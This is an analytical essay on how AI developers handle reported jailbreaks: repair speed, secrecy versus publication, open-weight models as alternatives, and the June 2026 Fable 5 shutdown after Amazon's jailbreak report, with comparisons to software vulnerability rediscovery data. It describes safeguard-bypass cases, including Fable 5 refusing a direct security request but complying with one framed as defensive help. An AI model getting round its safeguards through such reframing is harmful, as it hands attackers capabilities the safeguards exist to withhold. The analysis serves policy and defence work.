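When a software company releases a patch, customers choose when to install it. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions, work out what the flaw was, and use it against anyone who hasn't updated. But the developer of a hosted model changes only its own servers, so users have nothing to install, and an attacker sees only that a prompt has stopped working.

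Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes letting some vetted customers use its models without the classifiers that block answers in real time, because their legitimate work requires it. Fixing a classifier does not prevent misuse through those accounts. Anthropic also notes that a model running on a partner's systems may have different safeguards.

When developers repair jailbreaks quietly, outsiders also have trouble telling whether they have fixed the problem or done nothing. Outsiders can often inspect a software patch, but they can check a repair to a hosted model only by attacking the model again.

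### How fast a repair can be

In its 2025 report on safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, Anthropic expected that it could often deal with a jailbreak in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers. It expected that an attack exposing a more fundamental weakness might need a new kind of defence, which would take weeks to months.

Anthropic tested the faster method on about 16,000 prompts from the people who had attacked its earlier prototype. It had language models write many variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half of these prompts, then trained a classifier on the results. The share of attacks in the later half that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

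This was a good result, but the test had a weakness: the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier, so nobody was trying to get around the new one. An attacker whose jailbreak stops working will usually try something else. The repair also made the system wrongly block more legitimate questions, with the share rising from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions. Anthropic thought more training on harmless biology could reduce these errors.

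The value of secrecy differs greatly between the two speeds. The table uses the earlier formula to show, for three repair times, how many days an attacker can still expect to use a jailbreak if the tester keeps it secret until the fix. The 60-day column stands for a repair that takes "weeks to months".

| Attacker's average search time | 1-day fix | 10-day fix | 60-day fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.2 days | 8.0 days | 58.0 days |
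| 30 days | Under 0.1 days | 1.5 days | 34.1 days |
| 180 days | Under 0.1 days | 0.3 days | 9.0 days |

An attacker who needs a month on average to find a jailbreak gets little use from it if the developer fixes it in ten days, but more than a month of use if the fix takes sixty. If the developer fixes it within a day, even an attacker who needs only two days on average gets very little use from it. Fast fixes can therefore make up for much of secrecy's weakness against skilled attackers.

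Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be public and working on at most 10 to 20% of days. That forecast depends on both how often such jailbreaks appear and how quickly the company fixes them. If each fix took ten days, the forecast would hold only if new public jailbreaks appeared no more than once every 50 to 100 days.

Developers can also fix jailbreaks before release, when the public can't yet use them. Four private testing organisations began attacking GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before its general release, and OpenAI states that it mitigated everything they found before launch. Secrecy hinders attackers most at this stage, because the reported jailbreak is fixed before they can use it. It also does the public little harm, since customers don't yet have a product they could wrongly trust.

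### Blocking one jailbreak and closing its class

"Mitigated" can mean that the developer blocked the prompt a tester submitted, or that it blocked the whole class of attacks the prompt belongs to. Only the second does much to limit an attacker who can rephrase the prompt.

OpenAI's best-documented repair to GPT-5.6 stopped one attack, which OpenAI's own automated search had found. This doesn't show whether the repair would also have stopped variations on that attack. The UK's AI Security Institute expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones it had reported, so it was in effect predicting that OpenAI's repairs would not stop all jailbreaks of that kind.

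Anthropic tries to do better by generating variations. It had found that defending against one category of jailbreak could also protect against others that its classifiers had never seen, so it expected its defences to become stronger as repairs accumulated. But it conceded that some attacks would get around this kind of defence entirely and need a different one.

Anthropic fixed some jailbreaks faster than others, which suggests that Google is right that some need long-term work, and that Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that a few examples can be enough to fix others. A company can't tell which kind it has until somebody shows it the jailbreak, so Google's position is a weak reason for refusing reports.

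Some classes of jailbreak are hard to fix because the forbidden requests look like legitimate ones. In June 2026, while US government restrictions were keeping Claude Fable 5 offline, the software developer Simon Willison quoted an argument that the prompts behind the dispute had worked because they asked for defensive help. According to that argument, the model's ability to give such help "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs" (Willison, 2026). Anthropic later blocked the reported technique with a new classifier, so a repair was possible, but a classifier that blocks more attackers will tend to block more defenders as well.

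The same difficulty may explain why OpenAI's monitoring works less well on hacking than on biology. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the GPT-5.6 system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology conversations but only 80.6% of high-risk hacking ones. These examples are harder than ordinary traffic, so the system may miss a smaller share of real attacks. Even so, the results suggest that a developer fixing hacking jailbreaks one at a time still has a filter with sizeable gaps.

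### Repairs that outsiders could not confirm

Because of the configuration problem described earlier, the institute could not confirm that OpenAI's updates to GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards had worked. The Decoder pointed out that the public could already use the model through ChatGPT.

Other outside testers had also tried to break the safeguards against hacking, and OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak verified in those tests. That makes it more likely that the updates helped, but it doesn't show whether they stopped the institute's universal jailbreak, which was the most worrying result. The episode looks more like a mishap than neglect, but customers still had to trust OpenAI that the repair worked.

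An older fix can also stop working without anyone noticing. Developers can easily check for this if they keep every prompt that testers have reported and run them all again on each new model or classifier. Anthropic did something like this in 2025, when it replayed successful attacks from its earlier bounty. The new system blocked 98.3% of them, and the previous one had blocked 93.1%. This is one good reason for developers to keep a private archive of working jailbreaks, with full details, long after a fix.

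### Reports that got no answer

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI at the company's address for problems with its models. The email included screenshots of several very harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the only reply was automated. xAI may have acted on the report without saying so, but Barton-Cooper had no way of knowing.

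They also tried the reporting tools built into Google's products. A user can mark an answer as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. A separate form for legal complaints carries a warning that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken." Neither tool lets the user describe the jailbreak that produced the answer. A developer that receives only the answer may struggle to reproduce the attack, let alone block similar ones.

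Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to the silence, though they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular case. The motive is plausible. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of its model's risks could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. A company might then prefer not to acknowledge a report. Ignoring a report is also legally risky, because the sender can usually prove that the company received it.

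### The jailbreak that reportedly came back

On 6 March 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI of two jailbreaks that worked on many companies' models with almost the same wording. It notified Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) on 25 April, 50 days after the first notices and 17 days after the one to X.

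The note lists eight affected services for the first jailbreak, which its finder named "Inception", and seven for the second. CERT/CC rated each jailbreak as low in severity on its own, but thought an attack was more likely because they worked on so many services.

A customer could not have worked out from the note which services were safe. The note's summary says that various companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the entries for individual companies contain only one statement, from DeepSeek, which called the report a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its system's architecture. The other six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are listed as "Unknown", with no statement, though some may have told CERT/CC about their repairs in another way.

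A researcher who worked with CERT/CC on the jailbreaks has since written in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that one of them works again. According to *Anthropic* (2026), a report by the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, the researcher had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude, and Anthropic had marked both as "resolved". In autumn 2026, a few days before the company's stock-market listing, the researcher tried Inception again and found Claude vulnerable to the same prompts. The researcher says Anthropic didn't answer the new reports.

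The claim rests on the researcher's own account, but Anthropic could easily check it, since it has had the prompts since 2025. If the claim is true, the original repair may never have worked well, or Anthropic may have lost it while replacing one model with another. The company may also have decided that the jailbreak didn't matter much. Its 2025 classifiers concentrated on a few weapons-related uses, while the seven jailbreaks produced material ranging from recipes for petrol bombs and illegal drugs to advice on enriching uranium. A jailbreak that now produces only the milder material would be a lower priority than one that helps with a nuclear weapon. None of these explanations would justify leaving the word "resolved" in place.

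### Whether publicity speeds up repairs

Critics of secrecy expect developers to fix public flaws faster, and Anthropic's plan partly supports this. It lists four factors for deciding how to respond to a jailbreak and how quickly. The first is whether the jailbreak is widely known, and the others are how good it is, how much work the fix needs and how much the fix would inconvenience legitimate users. Giving public jailbreaks priority is sensible because more people can use them, but it means that a finder who keeps a jailbreak secret may wait longer for a fix. Outsiders can rarely tell how much longer.

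The Inception case suggests that publicity isn't enough to get a jailbreak fixed for good. That jailbreak was public from April 2025, and according to the researcher, it was working on Claude well over a year later. One of the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023 also still worked after months in public. Publicity about a low-severity jailbreak may put too little pressure on a company to keep its fix working.

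Developers have sometimes acted promptly on private reports. OpenAI addressed the testers' findings on GPT-5.6 before release, without anyone publishing the prompts. However, it had commissioned or agreed to the testing, and it knew that the institute would attack the model again and that the public would hear the outcome. xAI faced no such scrutiny when it received one email from an outsider. After a government took Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic had a repair within three weeks. In both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, someone could impose consequences for inaction without publishing attack instructions.

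The comparison is rough because the cases involve different companies and jailbreaks of very different severity. A fair test would need the dates of each report and each working fix, for public and private jailbreaks of similar severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would publish fix times, which don't show how to carry out an attack.

### Holding back a model until its filters improve

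In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of its most capable new models until its misuse filters improved.

The pause suggests that Anthropic no longer considered repairing each jailbreak soon after hearing of it good enough for its next models, at least with the filters it had. If it had, it would have had less reason to wait. This fits the institute's experience with GPT-5.6, where similar jailbreaks remained after the reported ones were repaired. Quick repairs may also come too late for weapons topics, where an attacker may need only one successful session. But the pause could have other explanations. "Improve" could also mean refusing fewer legitimate requests, and jailbreaking a stronger model could do more harm even if its filters are no worse than before.

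While a model is unreleased, its developer has time for repairs that take weeks or months, because ordinary attackers have no access to it. Legitimate users have to wait longer for the model as a result. Delaying a release does not protect models already on the market, where the developer still has to fix each jailbreak before somebody else finds it.

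## Open-weight and rival models as another route for attackers

Fixing a jailbreak in one hosted model protects only that model. An attacker whose jailbreak stops working can try a rival company's model, or download an open-weight one and run it privately. Keeping a jailbreak secret therefore denies attackers only the abilities they can't get elsewhere. Recent measurements suggest that open-weight models match a leading model's abilities within months.

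### Why nobody can patch released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people copy them onto machines the developer doesn't control. The developer can release a safer version later, but it can't make anyone switch, and the old copies keep working.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that refusal training is the main safeguard that stays with a published or stolen copy of a model, and that people can often reverse it easily. AISI concludes that publishing the weights of a dangerous model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also says open weights have real benefits, including private hosting and some kinds of safety research.

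Some open models resist misuse better than others before anyone tampers with them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and found that it refused most openly malicious hacking requests (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Public jailbreaks did little to reduce these refusals and often made the answers less detailed. But the model never refused when testers gave it ten tasks that involved writing attack code without an openly malicious purpose. CAISI treats all these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone running their own copy can remove the refusals.

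Keeping a jailbreak for an open-weight model secret only slightly limits what attackers can do. It has some effect because companies that host open models for customers can add classifiers and repair them, which hinders people who lack the hardware to run a large model themselves.

An open-weight developer also has one chance to fix flaws before it publishes the weights. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to its next model, GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During such a delay, the developer can still fix flaws that testers report. But if the fix is more refusal training, people can remove it once they have the weights.

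Researchers are looking for protections that are harder to remove. AISI points to possible methods in training, safeguards, auditing and access, and thinks that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk, although none guarantees safety. One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. An attacker who removes the model's refusals then gets less dangerous information from it, and has to train it on the missing material or supply the facts from another source.

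Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model should work better for biology than for hacking. Most customers would not notice if a general-purpose model lacked specialised facts about pathogens. The ability to find and exploit software flaws is harder to leave out because it overlaps heavily with the programming skill that customers want.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between closed and open models as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that performs about as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks the lag in general ability and, in *Open-weight models*, in hacking. CAISI has compared GLM-5.2 with earlier American models, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes CAISI's test of another Chinese model. *How far behind are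 open models?* used 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI's result | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
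| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 (October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

The lag is longer on private benchmarks, probably because developers can tune their models to the questions in public ones. Z.ai put GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. An attacker's target resembles a private test more than a public one, so the longer estimates of the lag may be closer to what attackers experience.

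AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models in hacking ability by six to ten months, and that the lag was shorter in mid-2026. It cautions that this is weak evidence of how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured.

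Nobody seems to have published an equally careful figure for biology. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so its result is evidence that GLM-5.2's refusals are weak, but doesn't show whether the model has dangerous knowledge.

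### What the open models still lacked

An average lag can hide large differences between tasks. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it could. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

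The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. It completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. At a 10% success rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. However, real networks often have defenders who would notice the failed attempts, and the simulation had none.

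In July 2026, keeping secret a jailbreak for one of the strongest hosted models could still deny attackers capabilities that Kimi K3 couldn't provide, namely complete browser attacks and more reliable network intrusions. Secrecy did much less to limit attackers who needed only simpler help.

Some of that difference soon disappeared. In August, Axios reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. An open model could now write complete attacks on a major browser, although the July result was for Chrome, so the Firefox result doesn't directly overturn it.

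Attackers may also find open models cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices for hosted use. A criminal who wants complete privacy needs their own hardware, and one with only consumer graphics chips must wait longer for equally capable models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for such chips matched the leading models of up to a year earlier.

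### How the lag limits the value of a secret

The earlier calculation treated an attacker's capability gain as constant until the developer fixed the jailbreak. In practice the gain shrinks as other models improve, even if the developer does nothing. Let *R* be the number of days until the attacker can get equivalent help from another model. Secrecy stops mattering after *R* days or after the fix, whichever comes first, so the smaller of *R* and the patch window *W* goes into the formula:

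days removed = *m*(1 − e^(−min(*W*, *R*)/*m*))

Suppose an attacker needs 180 days on average to find the jailbreak, and the developer never fixes it. If an open model catches up after 200 days, secrecy removes about 121 days of useful access. If one catches up after 120 days, secrecy removes about 88. If a tester finds the jailbreak late in the model's life, 45 days before an open model catches up, secrecy removes only about 40.

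When the developer fixes a new model within 30 days, the lag before a comparable open model appears makes no difference, because the fix arrives long before the open model does. The lag matters most for slow repairs, older models and agreements that keep a jailbreak secret forever. A technique that also works on the developer's next model is an exception, because it becomes more useful to attackers with each stronger model.

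When a single session can do lasting harm, as with instructions for a weapon, an attacker who fails to find the jailbreak can wait for an open model that gives the same answers. Secrecy therefore postpones the harm by at most *R* days. For hacking, AISI describes such a delay as time for defenders to prepare, and software companies can use it to repair their products. A delay of a few months is less useful in biology, where a vaccine may take years. The case for keeping biological jailbreaks secret indefinitely is therefore stronger if open models continue to lack the relevant knowledge, but SaferAI's result is a reason to doubt that they will.

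Rival hosted models can reduce *R* to zero. FAR.AI's tests showed that leading models differ widely in how easily their safeguards can be broken, so an attacker who fails against a well-defended model may succeed with a competitor's. The competitor could repair its own safeguards, but a report shared only with the first developer won't prompt it to do so.

### Amazon's report on Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 tested many of these questions in practice. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work. Both products use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

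In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards against hacking. It set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still get only harmless responses. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of testing by its own staff, the US government, AISI and private firms, none of whom found a universal jailbreak.

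On Thursday night, Amazon gave administration officials a report on how its researchers had got past the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. It isn't clear who initiated the contact, though a Politico source cited in Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

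Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because attacks using it could threaten the financial system (Fortune, 2026).

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" and provided no further details.

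At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Without a licence, Anthropic could no longer give any foreign national access to either model, including people inside the United States and its own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening.

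### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he refused.

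Sacks argued that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly dismiss a way around its guardrails as minor. He denied any connection with the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access. An official said other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because none was as capable as Mythos.

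If Mythos can do things that no other model can, a jailbreak that gave attackers access to those abilities would greatly increase what they could do. Anthropic maintained that Amazon's technique didn't provide that access.

The government may also have had reasons beyond Amazon's report. The letter cited a risk of the models being diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported, based on a single unnamed source, that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

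Nolan goes further, reporting that officials suspected the group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Albergotti's article describes access to Mythos without connecting it to the jailbreak. If the group had found the same jailbreak, Amazon's discretion had not kept it from one of the attackers officials feared most, but a jailbreak of Fable 5 was irrelevant if the group had reached Mythos some other way. Neither article presents evidence for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their discussions of the jailbreak.

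### An outside expert reads the report

Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused a direct request to look for security problems but responded to an ordinary request for defensive help, and the researchers turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris didn't consider this a failure of the safeguards, because defenders do such work every day, and she warned that fixing it would hold them back.

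Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report. They were objecting to the loss of a tool they relied on, and their signatures aren't independent evidence that the jailbreak was harmless.

### The repair and the return

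On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Four days later it lifted the controls altogether. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

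By then Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with eight other models. All eight, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce Fable 5's single exploit demonstration. One of them, the open-weight model Kimi K2.7, also found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anyone could download Kimi K2.7, so neither the export order nor a fix to Fable 5 could take this ability away from attackers.

Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The company says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. It admits that the new classifier wrongly flags routine coding and debugging more often.

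In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that defenders now get a weaker model for some of their daily work, while attackers can use open-weight and foreign models. She calls the restrictions security through obscurity because they make software flaws harder to find without removing them. She is criticizing the safeguards, not the decision to keep Amazon's report confidential. But if attackers had little to gain from the technique, the repair added little security to make up for giving defenders a weaker model for some work.

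Moussouris also predicted that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos within months. Kimi K3's results in July showed that they had not yet done so. If Epoch AI's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag holds for Fable 5, open models should match its hacking ability between early December 2026 and early January 2027.

### What confidentiality achieved

The technique in Amazon's report became public, although the report itself stayed confidential. Anthropic described the technique's general form in a statement on the evening of 12 June, and Fortune (2026) printed the wording of the key request on 15 June, four days after Amazon took the report to officials. Fable 5 was offline by then, so nobody could use the technique on it, and the new classifier blocked the technique when the model came back.

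Confidentiality therefore protected Fable 5 for about one day, from Amazon's call to the shutdown. Even then, it probably kept few capable attackers from finding the technique. The technique was an ordinary request for help with code, which a programmer might type without meaning to get past a safeguard, so attackers must have needed little time on average to find it. Going by Anthropic's evidence, the technique also gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from Kimi K2.7.

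Secrecy had a larger effect on people trying to judge how serious the flaw was. The government's letter gave Anthropic no specifics about the threat, and the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence. Moussouris, whom Anthropic had chosen, believed she was the only outside expert to have read the report. Customers who had lost access to the model, and foreign governments worried about depending on it, had to decide whether to believe Sacks or Anthropic.

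An interagency review could have provided a check, but Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that none had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

The government or Amazon could have told the public how many flaws Fable 5 had found, whether they were already known, and whether weaker models could find them too, without revealing how to repeat the attack. Anthropic gave its full comparison only on 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls. Agreed criteria, such as those in the severity scale that followed, might have shortened the argument, but only if someone with no stake in the outcome had the report and could apply them.

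Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could handle the examples in Amazon's report, which were easy, but not whether the technique would have got more from Fable 5 on harder problems, where the model's advantage over its rivals is greatest. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. An independent tester could check this by using the technique, with the new classifier switched off, on flaws that the weaker models can't find.

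## What the software record shows about rediscovery and publication

Most of the evidence on AI safeguards comes from a handful of tests and one large dispute. Software security has far more data on two of the same questions: whether others will find a known flaw on their own, which is called rediscovery, and what attackers do once a flaw becomes public. Nearly all of these data predate AI tools that search code for flaws. By spring 2026, open-source maintainers were reporting that different groups using such tools kept finding the same bugs.

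### Stockpiled flaws and reported flaws

Researchers seldom get to study flaws that someone has found and kept secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) draws on records of more than 200 exploits that a private group, code-named BUSBY, collected between 2002 and 2016. The exploits all used zero-days, flaws that had no public fix when the group found them.

Ablon and Bogart, researchers at the RAND Corporation, measured how often outsiders found the same flaws and made them public. They divided the 14 years into equal intervals and, at the end of each, discarded the flaws that had become public, as an organisation would when clearing out its stockpile. Outsiders had found and published a median of 5.76% of the stockpile with one-year intervals and 0.87% with 90-day intervals. With all 14 years as a single interval, the figure was about 40%.

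In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched the records of four open-source projects for serious flaws that two or more parties had independently reported to the software's makers.

| Software | Period | Flaws in sample | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
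| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The two studies measured different kinds of flaw. BUSBY chose flaws it could exploit, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws than people who report bugs do, and use different techniques. Many of the people in the second study used similar tools, which made them more likely to find the same flaws. These tools were often fuzzers, which feed a program junk data until it crashes. In many of the Chrome duplicates, one of the two discoveries came from Google's own fuzzing system.

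The studies also covered different time spans. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only between the first report and the public fix, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already public. More than 60% of the duplicates for Chrome and Android arrived within a month, but fixes had by then ended the count for many other flaws, so this figure doesn't show that a flaw is fairly safe after its first month. Ablon and Bogart could follow a flaw for years, but they counted only discoveries that became public. If another country's intelligence agency found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, their data would not include that discovery.

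The gap may be smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public. If flaws became public at a constant rate, that average would mean about 13% each year, more than twice the median yearly rate of 5.76%. The 6.9-year estimate uses only the 127 exploits with usable dates. The yearly rate varied widely, so its average could be well above its median.

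The rediscovery rates in the Harvard study of reported flaws, both overall and for single projects, depend on imperfect records. Two teams found Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that had gone unnoticed for years, within days of each other, but the project's records credit only one of them. Records can also overcount rediscoveries, because some people submit the same bug under several names to collect more than one reward. Herr and colleagues had to lower their first figures for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points, partly because an automated system had generated some of the Chrome duplicates.

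Less serious flaws seem to get more duplicate reports. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told Herr and colleagues that people had reported 16.9% of its most severe bugs more than once, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two tiers. If the most dangerous flaws are generally the hardest to find, secrecy protects them for longer than the average for all flaws suggests.

### What attackers do after publication

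In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras, who both worked at Symantec, studied data from 11 million computers running the company's security software. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before they were publicly disclosed, including 11 that nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average, and most affected few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw.

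Some of that rise comes from a change in how Bilge and Dumitras counted attacks. For the period before disclosure, they counted downloads of files that Symantec later recognised as malicious. For the period after, they counted detections by antivirus software, which can recognise far more attacks once Symantec knows what to look for. An attacker who changed the file slightly for each victim could be missed in the first count but included in the second. Better detection could easily explain a doubling but is unlikely to explain a 100,000-fold rise. The true effect is somewhere between those two figures, but it can't be estimated more precisely from these data.

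Bilge and Dumitras's evidence also counts against relying on secrecy. Attackers had been using these flaws for ten months on average before the public learned of them. The researchers usually couldn't tell when the software's maker had learned of a flaw, so they can't say how much of that time it was under embargo rather than unknown to the maker.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used a method that largely avoids the change in detection. They recorded all the traffic reaching 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, during nine short periods between November 2002 and December 2003. They searched the recordings for attacks on 328 flaws, using the same signatures for the periods before and after each flaw became public.

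Their estimates of the change in attacks, per computer per day, depend heavily on the statistical method:

| Change in a flaw's status | Comparing averages over time | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Published without a patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| Patched after publication | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| Published and patched together | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Both methods suggest that publishing a flaw brings more attacks, but their results differ on whether a later patch reduces them. The +0.74 is also uncertain, because nearly all of it comes from three early comparisons with standard errors about as large as the estimates, and the five later comparisons average close to zero. Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, which are the attacks a spy who knows of a secret flaw is most likely to make.

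Arora and colleagues also report a finding relevant to embargoes. The first attack came an average of 40 days after someone published a flaw without a patch, but only 16 days after someone published one with a patch. They infer that attackers learn something new from patches.

The amount of detail published may also affect attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws given limited disclosure. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the target organisations, but the total number of attacks did not differ. The effect was stronger when many flaws became public at once, possibly because attackers take advantage of periods when defenders are busy.

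The study used alerts from intrusion-detection systems at a security company's clients in 2006 and 2007, according to a class summary by Bhattacharya. The detection problem could therefore affect this study too. If publishing the details helps security companies write better alarms, the alarms will go off earlier even if attackers behave no differently. But the finding that attacks came earlier without becoming more numerous is plausible, and it supports a short embargo. Delaying attacks until after the patch is released means that at least some computers will no longer be vulnerable.

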